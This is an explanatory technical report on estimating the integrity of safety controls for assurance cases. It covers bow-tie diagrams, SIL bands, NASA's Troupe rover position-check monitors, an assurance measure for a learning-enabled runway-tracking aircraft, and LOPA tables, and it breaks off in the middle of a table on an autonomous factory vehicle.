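# Integrity Estimates for Safety Controls and Their Use in Assurance Cases

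## What is the integrity of a safety control?

A safety control is a measure that prevents a failure from leading to harm or limits the harm once the failure has occurred. Examples include the relief valve on a boiler and software that rejects implausible sensor readings. Safety engineers often estimate the probability that a control will stop a failure it is meant to stop, and they call this probability the control's integrity. A NASA rover project gave two of its controls a first estimate of 99 percent, which means that each would let through one in a hundred of the failures that reached it.

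The integrity estimate lowers the calculated risk, which then goes into an assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or otherwise fit for a stated use. A regulator who accepts the case also accepts the integrity figures in it. Denney (2024), in *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE*, traces the adoption of assurance cases to the 1990 inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which recommended them for offshore installations. They are now also used in defence, medicine, transport and nuclear power.

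### The bow-tie diagram

A household that cooks with oil and owns a smoke alarm can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Cooking is the hazard. In *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*, Clothier, Denney and Pai use "hazard" to mean a normal, even desirable, activity or condition that can do harm if people lose control of it. A pan left on the heat is a threat, a direct cause of losing control. The resulting kitchen fire is the top event, the moment control is lost, and the death of someone asleep upstairs is the consequence.

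A bow-tie diagram puts the top event in the middle, with threats fanning in from the left and consequences fanning out to the right. Each path from one threat to one consequence is a risk scenario, and the analyst places each control at the point on the path where it acts.

| Threat | Prevention control | Top event | Recovery control | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan left on the heat | Hob cuts out when it overheats | Kitchen fire | Smoke alarm | Death of a sleeper |
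| Wiring fault in a toaster | Fuse | Kitchen fire | Smoke alarm | Death of a sleeper |

A smoke alarm saves people only if they wake, understand the noise and get out. Engineers therefore group controls into barriers, where a barrier is a safety function made up of one or more controls. In this example, the barrier is "warn the household and get it out", and its controls include the alarm, an escape plan and a clear staircase.

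A demand is an occasion when a control is needed because the failure it guards against has occurred. Controls on the same path face different demands. Every forgotten pan is a demand on the hob's cut-out, but only the pans the cut-out fails to deal with become demands on the alarm.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Initial risk is the risk before the analyst accounts for the controls under study, and residual risk is the risk afterwards. Suppose a house has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a night-time fire that would kill someone who slept through it. If the warning barrier works 99 times in 100, the residual risk of a death is one in 100,000 a year.

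Real diagrams have the same parts. *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, by Denney, Pai and Whiteside, describes the bow-ties in a NASA safety case for flying small drones beyond their pilots' sight. In one of them, the top event is a loss of safe separation from a piloted aircraft, and the consequence is a midair collision. The US aviation regulator approved the flights based on that case. The paper's method identifies the measures already in place before setting the initial risk level. That level already accounts for those measures, so an analyst who starts from it must not credit them again.

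### The definition, and why the context belongs to it

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, define the integrity of a barrier or control as the probability that it is not breached, meaning that it reduces risk as intended in a stated operating context and scenario. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has a similar definition for industrial protective systems but adds a time limit. The system must perform when required, under all the stated conditions, within a stated period.

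An estimate of a control's integrity must specify the conditions it applies to. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) reports an experiment in which researchers closed the door of the room where the fire was. So little smoke escaped that alarms in the hallway and adjacent rooms did not detect any. For a fire behind a closed door, the integrity of that hallway alarm is close to zero, however well it works with the door open, so a single percentage could not be accurate for both scenarios.

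An integrity estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a demand. According to MHCLG's *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (2026), fire services in England attended 26,180 dwelling fires in the year to March 2026. An alarm sounded and alerted someone in 48 percent of them, sounded without raising the alarm in 10 percent and failed to operate in 19 percent. The remaining 23 percent were in homes with no alarm. In homes with alarms, the alarm sounded in about 75 percent of fires and raised the alarm in about 62 percent. The first figure is nearer to the integrity of the control, and the second to that of the warning function it serves. The second figure is too low, however, because it counts some fires in which the alarm was no longer needed. Ahrens notes that in earlier English data a person had raised the alarm before the system operated in about three-fifths of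 the fires where an alarm sounded to no effect.

In the United States, Ahrens found that alarms operated in 88 percent of home fires between 2012 and 2016, counting only homes with alarms and fires large enough to set them off. Including the small fires lowers the share to about 73 percent, close to the English figure. The 88 percent is useful for testing a sensor, but the lower figure better shows how often a household with an alarm gets a warning from it. Performance also varied with the power source. In fires that were large enough, alarms wired to the mains operated 94 percent of the time and battery alarms 81 percent.

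When fires are weighted by deaths, the American share falls from 88 to 71 percent. A silent alarm is one of the reasons a fire becomes fatal, so the 71 percent understates the alarm's integrity in dangerous fires. For the same reason, a sample of accidents contains a disproportionate number of failed controls.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without specifying where and how people will use it. A driving system that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm, and a buyer cannot tell from an average over the two which case applies. Denney and Pai avoid this problem in their taxiing aircraft example by tying each integrity value to conditions such as a wet runway at dusk.

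Papers use the term "integrity" differently, which can mislead readers. Clothier and colleagues distinguish it from reliability, which covers every failure of a barrier, while integrity covers only the dangerous ones. For example, a burned-out test light makes a fire alarm less reliable, but the alarm may still detect every fire. Denney points out that the two are equal when every part of a control's function affects safety. In their drone paper, Denney and colleagues define integrity as the likelihood that a barrier is compromised in a dangerous way, so an integrity of 0.99 in this report would be 0.01 in theirs. In this report, a higher integrity always means a better control.

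### What 99 percent converts to

Two short formulas connect the common ways of stating the figure:

miss probability = 1 − integrity

risk reduction factor = 1 ÷ miss probability

An integrity of 99 percent is equivalent to a miss probability of 0.01 and a risk reduction factor of 100. Industrial standards group these values into safety integrity levels, or SILs, which are bands of required reliability for a safety function. The bands in the table come from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop guide to the international standard IEC 61508.

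| Integrity | Miss probability | Risk reduction factor | Misses in 10,000 demands | Band for rarely used functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | Just below SIL 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | SIL 1, at its upper edge |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | SIL 2, at its upper edge |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | SIL 3, at its upper edge |

A small change in a control's integrity percentage can mean a large change in how much it misses. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent removes nine out of ten misses, as does going from 90 to 99. Likewise, if a control rated at 99 percent achieves only 98, twice as much harm gets past it as its rating implies.

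An integrity of exactly 99 percent, which means a miss probability of 0.01, is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. SIL 1 covers miss probabilities from 0.01 up to, but not including, 0.1, so 0.01 belongs to SIL 1 and SIL 2 starts just below it. Telling 99.0 percent from 99.1 percent would take an enormous amount of testing, so nobody should rely on which side of the boundary a nearby estimate falls.

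These bands apply only to functions that are rarely called on, which HSE takes to mean no more than once a year. For functions called on more often, the standard uses a rate of dangerous failures per hour, because the number of misses depends on how frequent the demands are. A control that works 99 percent of the time misses about once in a thousand years if it faces one demand every ten years, but about once every ten days if it faces ten demands a day. A software check on a glitchy sensor may well face demands that frequently, and then a 99 percent catch rate does not make it a SIL 1 function. Even when demands are rare, the catch rate alone is not enough, because IEC 61508 also sets requirements at each SIL for fault tolerance and for how engineers develop the software.

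HSE assumes that a human operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. It allows that one in a hundred may be achievable where designers have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. A control rated at 99 percent is therefore supposed to be as reliable as an operator working under those exceptional conditions.

### Accuracy, availability and confidence

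People often quote one of three other percentages as if it were integrity.

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that a model or a check gets right, while integrity concerns only the demands, which are the inputs that matter. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sensor readings are bad. A check that accepts every reading is 99 percent accurate but stops none of the bad ones. A second check catches 99 of the bad readings but also rejects 500 good ones. Its accuracy is only 95 percent, but its catch rate, the share of relevant failures it finds and stops, is 99 percent. Integrity estimates should therefore use the catch rate. Accuracy becomes a worse guide to integrity as failures become rarer.

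False alarms on the 500 good readings can still cause harm, even though they are not misses. Ahrens notes that people often disable the power to smoke alarms because of unwanted alarms. An oversensitive control can lose its integrity later in the same way, if its users tire of the false alarms and disable it.

Availability is the share of time that equipment is in working order and ready to act. HSE treats integrity as a function of both availability and performance, where performance means doing the right thing in time once called on. Availability can be poor regardless of performance. Ahrens describes a follow-up in Dallas of smoke alarms with long-life lithium batteries, in which 84 percent were working in the group visited in the second year after installation and 22 percent in the tenth-year group. For industrial hardware, engineers calculate availability. The 61508 Association's worked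 example includes a shutdown valve assembly that has 2.1 hidden dangerous failures per million hours and is tested once a year. A hidden failure goes unnoticed for half a year on average, or 4,380 hours, so the probability that the valve won't work when needed is about 0.0000021 × 4,380, or 0.009 (leaving repair time aside). That gives a single valve an integrity of just over 99 percent, or about 98 percent if it is tested every two years.

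The calculation covers only broken valves, so it leaves out a working valve that is too small for the pipe. In the English fire data, missing and defective batteries account for about 5 percent of the cases in which an alarm did not operate. In 66 percent, the smoke never reached the detector or the fire was in an area the system did not cover. Many of those alarms would presumably have passed a button test earlier that day.

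Confidence is easy to mistake for integrity because both can be expressed as probabilities, such as 99 percent. Integrity is a property of the control, while confidence is how strongly the evidence justifies believing a claim about the control. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, describe a dependability case as supporting a claim at a particular level of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, say the purpose of an assurance case is to provide justifiable confidence in its main claim, and then ask how much confidence a given case provides.

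"It works 99 percent of the time" and "we are 99 percent sure it works" are different claims. The first could describe an alarm that fails at random, on average in one fire out of a hundred. The second could describe a new design that has a 1 percent chance of an undiscovered flaw. If it has the flaw, it detects no fires, and otherwise it detects every fire. Either alarm has a 1 percent chance of missing a single fire. Over a hundred fires, the first has a 63 percent chance of missing at least one, while the second has a 1 percent chance of missing all hundred and otherwise misses none. One successful test with real smoke would show that the second alarm does not have the flaw, but would provide almost no evidence about the first alarm's failure rate.

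Most real claims need both an integrity figure and a level of confidence in it, as in "we are 90 percent confident that the integrity is at least 99 percent". Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that certainty about such claims is rarely available, and that much of the doubt comes from lack of knowledge, so expert judgement will still play a part. The two numbers can also move in opposite directions. Further testing may raise confidence in an old smoke alarm without making it better at detecting smoke, while a new, better alarm may have higher integrity but, for now, much less evidence behind it.

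## Where did NASA's rover project get its 99 percent figure?

The figure comes from Troupe, a project at NASA's Ames Research Center to develop a fleet of rovers that map unknown terrain together. Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues give it once, as an initial estimate, in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, a paper for the SciTech 2024 conference. They do not explain where it came from or report a measured catch rate. The paper is about tools for tracking such estimates while a system is in use, and Troupe is the worked example, so the 99 percent may have been only a starting value for the demonstration.

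### The rovers and their position readings

*Design, Formalization, and Verification of Decision Making for Intelligent Systems*, by Hejase, Katis and Mavridou, describes a fleet of four to ten rovers. Each rover first maps its own zone while staying in radio contact. The rovers then form a line, move beyond the range of the base station and relay their data back to it.

Every rover runs the same software, which consists of separate applications that exchange messages. One of them, LOCIO, works out the rover's position from a radio sensor and publishes it for the navigation and mapping applications. An error in that position can send the rover to the wrong place or misplace obstacles on the map it shares with the other rovers. Sljivo and colleagues are concerned that the rover may hit an obstacle, or may sit still waiting for a position good enough to act on.

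The sensor is noisy, so the software passes its readings through a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the rover's next position from its last estimate and its motion, then moves that prediction partway towards the new reading. How far it moves the prediction depends on how noisy the designers assume the sensor to be.

That method works well for small errors. According to *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), a Kalman filter mainly assumes that sensor errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and that the uncertainty stays the same from one reading to the next. A wildly wrong reading fits neither assumption. Suppose a rover is at the 3-metre mark and the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each reading. A reading of 3.1 metres shifts the estimate by 2 centimetres, which later readings soon cancel out, but a reading of 53 metres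 shifts it by 10 metres. Such readings can make the filter diverge, meaning its estimate moves away from the true position instead of settling on it.

### The two controls

The Troupe team had seen two kinds of large wrong value. Some are clearly out of range, and software can detect them by comparing each reading with a fixed threshold. Others look reasonable on their own but cannot be right for that rover at that moment, and detecting them requires knowing the rover's speed, heading and pattern of movement. In a room 10 metres long, for example, a reading of 53 metres fails a threshold test. A reading of 8 metres passes, but it must be wrong if the rover was at 3 metres one second earlier and cannot drive faster than 1 metre per second.

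The team designed a separate control for each kind. On the project's bow-tie diagram, the Kalman filter is the control that keeps a noisy sensor from causing a wrong position. Large wrong values appear as escalation factors, which are conditions that weaken a control, and the two new controls protect the filter from them. Only a large wrong value places a demand on the new controls, so the 99 percent figure does not cover ordinary noise, which the filter has to handle itself. Sljivo and colleagues state that the residual risk of a wrong position depends completely on these three controls.

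They also publish five requirements for some of the protective measures:

| Requirement | What the software must do |
|---|---|
| L5-LOC-001 | A runtime monitor raises an invalid-location flag when it detects an invalid change of location. |
| L5-LOC-002 | LOCIO watches for impossible changes of value and raises an invalid-location flag. |
| L5-LOC-003 | LOCIO processes the raw positions before publishing them and discards any that are out of bounds. |
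| L5-LOC-004 | A runtime monitor raises a flag if the position quality factor stays critical for more than one second without recovering to low. |
| L5-LOC-005 | LOCIO's position average includes only values whose invalid-location flag is false. |

A runtime monitor is a program that checks whether a system follows a stated rule while it runs. L5-LOC-003 describes the threshold check. L5-LOC-001 puts the check for impossible movement in a separate monitor, and L5-LOC-002 puts a similar check inside LOCIO. L5-LOC-004 deals with a signal that stays poor for a while, but it would not remove a single bad reading from an otherwise good signal.

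L5-LOC-005 matters because a flagged value can still do harm if the software averages it in with the rest. The movement check has to flag the value and the software then has to leave it out, so a fault in either step is a miss.

None of the five requirements includes a percentage. L5-LOC-003, for example, requires LOCIO to discard every out-of-bounds value. An integrity estimate has to allow for software faults that keep a control from meeting its requirement. It also has to allow for failures that the control misses even when it meets the requirement, for instance because someone set the bounds too wide.

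### What the estimate covers

Sljivo and colleagues give the figure in a single sentence. Their first estimate "for both controls" was that 99 percent of large value failures would be stopped before reaching the Kalman filter. They cite no test, calculation, supplier's data or earlier project to support the estimate, and they do not say who made it. They also do not say how far off a reading must be to count as a large value failure, or what operating conditions the figure applies to.

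The 99 percent figure most likely came from engineering judgement, since the team gave the same round number to two very different checks. One check simply compares a reading with a threshold, and if it works it should catch almost everything beyond that threshold. The other has to recognise impossible movements using estimates of speed and heading, which can be wrong. Measured catch rates for the two would probably differ.

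The wording also allows two readings. The 99 percent could apply to each control, so that each catches 99 percent of its own kind of failure and together they catch 99 percent of all large wrong values, whatever the mix. Or it could describe only the combined result, in which case one control could be much weaker than the other. For example, if nine in ten large wrong values are out of range and the threshold check catches all of them, the movement check could miss one in ten of the rest and the total would still be 99 percent. The first reading is the usual one, and the one that fits the phrase "for both controls".

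Other parts of Troupe had firmer evidence. Hejase and colleagues wrote 196 requirements for the application that decides what a rover does next, then tested a model of that application with a model checker, a program that searches for any way to break a rule. The 95 requirements about moving from one state to another did not hold as written. One of them, for example, did not account for a competing transition with higher priority. The team corrected the requirements, and the model checker then proved them. This kind of proof works because the requirements concern only the software's logic. A catch rate also depends on which errors the radio sensor produces and how often, which can only be determined from sensor data.

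### How the team planned to track the figure

Sljivo and colleagues intended the initial estimate to be revised. They argue that estimating such quantities once, at design time, is not enough because both the system and its environment change. They propose defining assurance measures and evaluating them throughout operation.

The paper bases its assurance measures on the events and controls in the bow-tie diagram that most influence the residual risk of the top event. The measures formalise the risk of those events and the integrity of those controls. The calculated risk changes, for instance, if bad raw positions become more likely or if the controls that stop them lose integrity. The paper gives three examples of measures: the number of times the software has detected a position error, the number of times a wrong position has degraded the rover's performance, and the trend in the position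 error over the last few seconds.

None of these is an integrity figure. Software that has detected 99 position errors has a catch rate of 99 percent if there were 100 errors and 50 percent if there were 198. The count is the same either way because missed errors are not recorded. The count of degraded performance is more informative about misses, since a missed error may make the rover stop or stray. Someone would still have to establish that the wrong position was the cause. A rising trend might give early warning that the filter is diverging, but it does not show what share of bad readings the controls stopped.

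### From a written requirement to the ground display

The team wrote its requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that accepts a restricted form of English in which every sentence has one precise meaning. L5-LOC-004, the requirement about signal quality, shows how the rest of the process works. The software rates the position signal as critical, low or good, with critical the worst. In FRET's language the requirement becomes:

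*whenever pos_qf_critical LOCIO shall within 1 seconds satisfy pos_qf_low*

The opening words give the condition, LOCIO is the component responsible, and the rest gives the time limit and the required response. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic, a mathematical notation for what must be true and when. It also has a simulator in which an engineer can switch the signals on and off to see when the requirement fails.

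The simulator is useful because small differences in wording can matter. Taken literally, this version requires the signal to reach "low" within a second. A signal that jumped straight from critical to good would violate it, unless the team had defined "low" to include anything better.

A program called R2U2 then checks the requirement on board the rover. It converts the quality rating into true-or-false values and evaluates the temporal logic formula against them. In Troupe it runs once a second, which puts little load on the computer but is coarse for testing a one-second limit. R2U2 publishes the result as a message, another application sends it to the ground, and operators can see it live in OpenC3 Cosmos, the project's ground control software.

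The results of the check for invalid locations appear on the same screens but come through different tools. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues introduced Ogma in 2022 to help translate FRET requirements into Copilot, a language for writing runtime monitors. Ogma takes a requirement and a list of which messages carry which data, and generates an application that re-evaluates the requirement whenever new data arrive. The application can also count violations.

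Copilot comes with a verifier that proves that the generated code behaves as its specification requires, but not that the specification is a good one. If an engineer enters too high a maximum speed for the rover, the monitor will apply that limit correctly and let impossible movements through. *R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, Rozier and Jones, 2025) makes a similar point about runtime monitors in general, describing their effectiveness as highly sensitive to correct configuration.

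The information reached the ground display but not the assurance case. Sljivo and colleagues list connecting the ground control software to the assurance case as future work, so a worrying count on the screen would not have changed the 99 percent figure unless someone edited it.

FRET could not have expressed the 99 percent in any case, because none of the 160 requirement templates it offered at the time allowed a probability. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues have since added a field for one, described in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), so an engineer can now write "with probability > 0.99". They attach the probability to the response, which makes it the probability of responding once a demand has occurred. If it applied to the whole requirement, including the condition that creates the demand, a component that always failed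 could still pass as long as the condition rarely arose. For example, a position check that caught nothing would meet a 99 percent requirement on any rover whose sensor seldom went wrong.

Even so, a probability in a requirement is a target, and it needs its own source. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) used the new field for a robot that helps people get dressed. One requirement was that the robot detect possible collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy". They turned this into a probability of at least 0.9, based on a specialist's experience of running dressing experiments in the laboratory. That is also a judgement rather than a measured rate, but a reader can at least see whose judgement it was and what experience it was based on.

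### The test with one rover

Sljivo and colleagues tried out the monitors on a single rover. It stood still on a table for the first minute. Then someone moved it slightly for half a minute, took it off the table and put it back. At about 130 seconds they moved it away quickly, and 20 seconds later they returned it to the table.

The Copilot monitor counted violations of the invalid-location rule, and these coincided with unreasonable estimates of position and speed along one axis. This is some evidence that the monitor responds to the right events, but it does not give a catch rate, because the team did not report how many large wrong values the sensor produced, including any that the monitor missed. Some of the flagged readings may have been correct, since a person can move a rover faster than its wheels can. To measure the catch rate, the team could have recorded the rover's true position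 with a separate instrument, or fed in known wrong values and counted how many reached the filter.

The signal-quality requirement, L5-LOC-004, failed only during start-up. After that, the quality sometimes dropped below its optimal level of 70 percent while the rover was moving, but it never fell to the low or critical level. Nothing triggered the requirement again, so the absence of later violations is not evidence that the signal would recover in time from a critical drop.

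The test did reveal a trade-off in using the one-second average that the sensor's firmware supplies. When R2U2 used that average to judge whether the rover was moving, it tended to ignore brief false alarms but was affected by dropouts in the signal. Averaging would also affect the catch rate, because a single bad reading is harder to recognise once the firmware has blended it with good ones.

### Two meanings of "assurance measure"

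When Sljivo and colleagues introduce quantitative assurance measures, they cite Asaadi, Denney and Pai's 2019 conference paper, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, which uses the term differently. In that paper, an assurance measure uses probabilities to express how confident one can be that a component or system has a stated property, whereas the Troupe examples are mostly counts of events.

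Asaadi and colleagues applied their version to a whole system in 2020, using an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A camera on the wing sends images to a neural network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The assurance measure is the probability that the nose wheel stays within 2 metres of the centreline.

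The aircraft cannot directly measure its true distance from the centreline, so the researchers inferred it with a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence one another over time. The model divides the possible positions across the runway into nine intervals. At each moment it assigns a probability to each interval, using the camera image, the neural network's recent estimates, an alarm for unusual images and the aircraft's earlier position. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven intervals within 2 metres of the centreline.

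In one simulated scenario, the sum was about 95 percent. The model also forecast the aircraft's position over the next two seconds, in six equal steps, because the aircraft would take about that long to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. If the probability of being beyond the limit reached 30 percent, the researchers treated the safety claim as no longer true, and the system could slow or stop the aircraft. They chose the 30 percent threshold with the help of their industry partners' engineering judgement, as a compromise between running off the runway and stopping too often.

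This 95 percent applies to one aircraft at one moment and may change with the next image, whereas the rover project's 99 percent is a share of failures over the long run. One bad reading would not change the 99 percent, but a long series of misses would be a reason to revise it.

Asaadi and colleagues did measure something close to a catch rate when they checked the model. The flight simulator recorded the aircraft's true position, so they could count how often the model detected that the aircraft was more than 2 metres off the centreline. They did the same for the neural network's own estimate of the distance.

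| Simulated conditions | Violations the neural network detected | Violations the model detected | Safe positions the model recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 80% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 98% |

The researchers used a differently trained neural network for the last two rows, so the rows do not isolate the effect of light and weather. Detection rates still varied widely, from 99 percent of violations in the overcast midday test to 80 percent in the clear late-morning one, where the model missed violations twenty times as often. In the overcast test, the model also mistook a fifth of the safe positions for violations. Unlike the Troupe figure, the 99 percent in this table comes from a comparison with the truth under stated conditions, although all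 the data came from a simulator.

Asaadi and colleagues also distinguish an assurance measure from a runtime monitor. A monitor directly evaluates a property of the system, usually in its current state. An assurance measure describes confidence in what people know about that property. It draws on several sources, which may include monitors, and can be predictive. By this definition, the Troupe error counts are the output of monitors.

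Later slides by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, give more precise terms for the counts. A measure is something people can observe directly, a metric is a value they calculate from measures, and an indicator is a target for a metric over a stated period. In Troupe, a position reading would be a measure, the number of flagged readings per hour would be a metric, and a limit on that number would be an indicator. The term "assurance measure", defined more broadly as any quantity people track to show whether a claim in the assurance case still holds, covers both the rover's error counts and the runway probability.

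## Where do first estimates of integrity come from?

A team usually needs an integrity figure before it has a finished control to test, because the figure helps the team decide whether one control is enough. Engineers get that first figure by working backwards from a safety target, looking up a value in a generic table, asking experts, or using whatever early test data exist. All four methods can produce a figure of 99 percent, but each justifies a different claim, as the table in this section shows for an imaginary software check.

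| Source | What an engineer can say | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a safety target | The check must stop at least 99 percent of bad readings if the system is to meet its target. | That it does |
| Generic table | Controls of this kind miss about one demand in 100, give or take a factor of ten. | That this check performs like the others |
| Expert judgement | Three engineers who know the sensor expect between 2 and 60 misses in 1,000. | That the engineers are right |
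| Early test data | The check stopped 198 of 200 bad readings in the laboratory. | That it will do as well in use |

### A share of a safety target

A safety target sets the highest acceptable probability of a harmful event, and engineers divide that probability among the parts of the system. For a single control, the calculation can be very short:

required miss probability = acceptable rate of misses ÷ rate of demands

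Suppose a rover's sensor produces one large wrong value an hour, and the project can accept one reaching the position filter every 100 hours. The miss probability must then be 0.01 or lower, so the control needs an integrity of at least 99 percent. If the sensor produced two such values an hour, the requirement would rise to 99.5 percent, although the control had not changed.

Pai (2025) works through a longer example in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. An aircraft carries a camera and a neural network to detect the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. The system warns the crew if the aircraft is taxiing towards one.

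The calculation begins with the severity of a failure. Pilots are still mainly responsible for seeing the signs, and the system is extra protection in case they are distracted. The safety assessment therefore rates a faulty warning as minor, and US aviation guidance allows minor failures an average probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour. If the aircraft depended on the system to brake by itself, the rating would presumably be more severe and all the later figures stricter.

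The next step uses a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the failures that could cause it. Pai keeps the probability budgets from an earlier assessment of the same system, in which the learned component's budget for missed signs was 4 in 10,000 per flight. That is about a tenth of what the overall objective allows over a four-hour flight. Since an aircraft meets two of these signs per flight on average, the assessment halved the figure to 2 in 10,000. Pai still states this limit per flight, but also as a probability of at least 0.9998 of detecting a sign, so the component needs an integrity of 99.98 percent.

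The network gets several chances to detect each sign. The earlier assessment assumed a top taxiing speed of 30 knots, a detection distance of up to 85 metres, a pilot who takes three seconds to react, and brakes that slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. On those figures, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, and the design allows for 12 images in that time.

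The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. It misses the sign only if seven or more images are misses. If every image has the same miss probability *p* and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of missing the sign:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed from *i* = 7 to 12

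Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images are the misses. The result equals 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which reduces the result to about 5 in 100,000. So a network that misses one image in ten could, in principle, be good enough for a component that must detect 99.98 percent of signs.

That allowance depends heavily on the confirmation threshold. Requiring five detections instead of six would raise the highest acceptable miss probability per image to between 17 and 18 percent, and requiring seven would lower it to between 8 and 9 percent. The earlier assessment used a threshold of five and a different formula, and allowed 19 percent. A low threshold also makes it easier for a few mistaken detections to cause a false alarm. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that ignoring them makes the requirements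 too optimistic.

A more serious difficulty is that the misses are not independent. Twelve images taken in 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light, so glare that hides it in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, a miss in one image means a miss in all 12, and a network that misses 10 percent of images also misses 10 percent of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

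Pai accepts that the images are correlated, but uses the binomial model only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify with realistic sequences of images. This works if they also test the whole component against the limit for missed signs, as Pai requires. A network that passed only the test on single images could still miss far too many signs.

Pai also limits the share of misses in any one window to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. This allows two misses in 12. A network that exactly met the 10 percent requirement would exceed the limit by chance in about one window in nine, and the software can confirm a sign even with six misses. The limit therefore seems more useful as a warning than as a pass mark.

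Aviation guidelines avoid giving ordinary software a failure probability and instead require more rigorous development where failures would be more severe. Pai makes an exception for the neural network because its errors have a long-run frequency that depends on the images it receives. The same reasoning can apply to the rover's position checks.

### A generic table

The chemical industry has the most developed tables, because it needs figures for thousands of similar valves, alarms and shutdown systems. Its analysts use them in layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, a simplified method for judging whether the risk of one accident scenario is acceptable. The analyst estimates how often the initial failure occurs each year, then divides that frequency by a factor for each independent barrier. This factor, called the barrier's credit, is usually 10 or 100.

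*Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), co-written by two of LOPA's originators, reviews how companies use the method. The table combines some of the paper's values with values from two British guidance documents, HSE's *Control systems* and *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which deals with overflowing petrol tanks.

| Control | Miss probability | Condition | Source |
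|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control system that shares parts with the cause of the accident | 0.1 at best | The analyst shows that the two are independent enough | *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* |
| Operator response | 0.1, or 0.01 at best | Claiming 0.01 takes exceptional design and training, which managers keep under review | HSE |
| Pressure relief valve | 0.01 | Nothing blocks the flow through it | Bridges and colleagues |
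| Relief valve with ordinary block valves next to it | 0.1 | Applies until the site has audited how often staff leave a block valve closed, or has installed a safer arrangement | Bridges and colleagues |

The conditions for human response are demanding. Under industry guidance that HSE refers to, every safety alarm needs a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and operators must be trained in it. The alarm must stand out from others and stay on view while it is active. The site must also state and verify its assumptions about operator workload. If a company claims fewer than one miss in ten, HSE treats the alarm and the operator together as a safety system that needs its own SIL.

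Chambers (2016) lists cases in which HSE would reject a claim of credit for the operator because the barrier is not independent. In one, the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display. In another, the operator has other demands on their time.

An analyst may credit the same alarm in one scenario but not in another. Beedle (2020) analyses a vessel that may overfill because its level controller fails or because an operator makes a mistake during start-up. The high-level alarm takes its signal from the level controller, so a controller failure may silence the alarm too. Beedle therefore gives the alarm no credit when the controller has failed, but assigns it a miss probability of 0.1 for the operator's mistake.

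The fuel storage guidance sets a further limit on claims for ordinary control systems. A company cannot claim a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years, even if its own records look better, unless it builds and runs the system to the stricter standard for safety systems. One reason is that staff may make small changes to an ordinary control system without re-evaluating it, so a good record may not apply to the current system.

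Hardware values also depend on what the analyst counts as part of the control. Bridges and colleagues describe company studies in which relief valves failed on 0.1 to 2 percent of demands. The block valves beside them, which staff close for maintenance, were left closed 1 to 4 percent of the time, despite tags marking them as sealed open. An analyst who looked up only the relief valve's failure rate would have left out closed block valves, which may be the most likely reason for the control to fail.

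Published values can also be wrong. The first LOPA textbook, in 2001, gave a relief valve a miss probability of 0.001 in an example table. The committee for a companion book later concluded from industry data that 0.01 was more likely, so analysts who had copied the original value had assumed one-tenth as many misses as the newer value implies. Bridges and colleagues say that a typical value could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They also say that companies picking values from a list without checking that their own equipment achieves them is a major problem. Their criticism is based on consulting experience, not a survey, but it carries some weight because they have strong reasons to defend the method.

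HSE has funded work on extending these methods to AI. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, applies an adapted LOPA to a self-driving factory vehicle, and notes that the proposal does not necessarily reflect HSE policy. In one scenario, changes in the vehicle's surroundings make its navigation less reliable, which leads to a collision about once in ten years if nothing intervenes. The worksheet gives credit to four protections:

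| Protection | Miss probability | Concern or reassurance noted in the worksheet |
|---|---|---|
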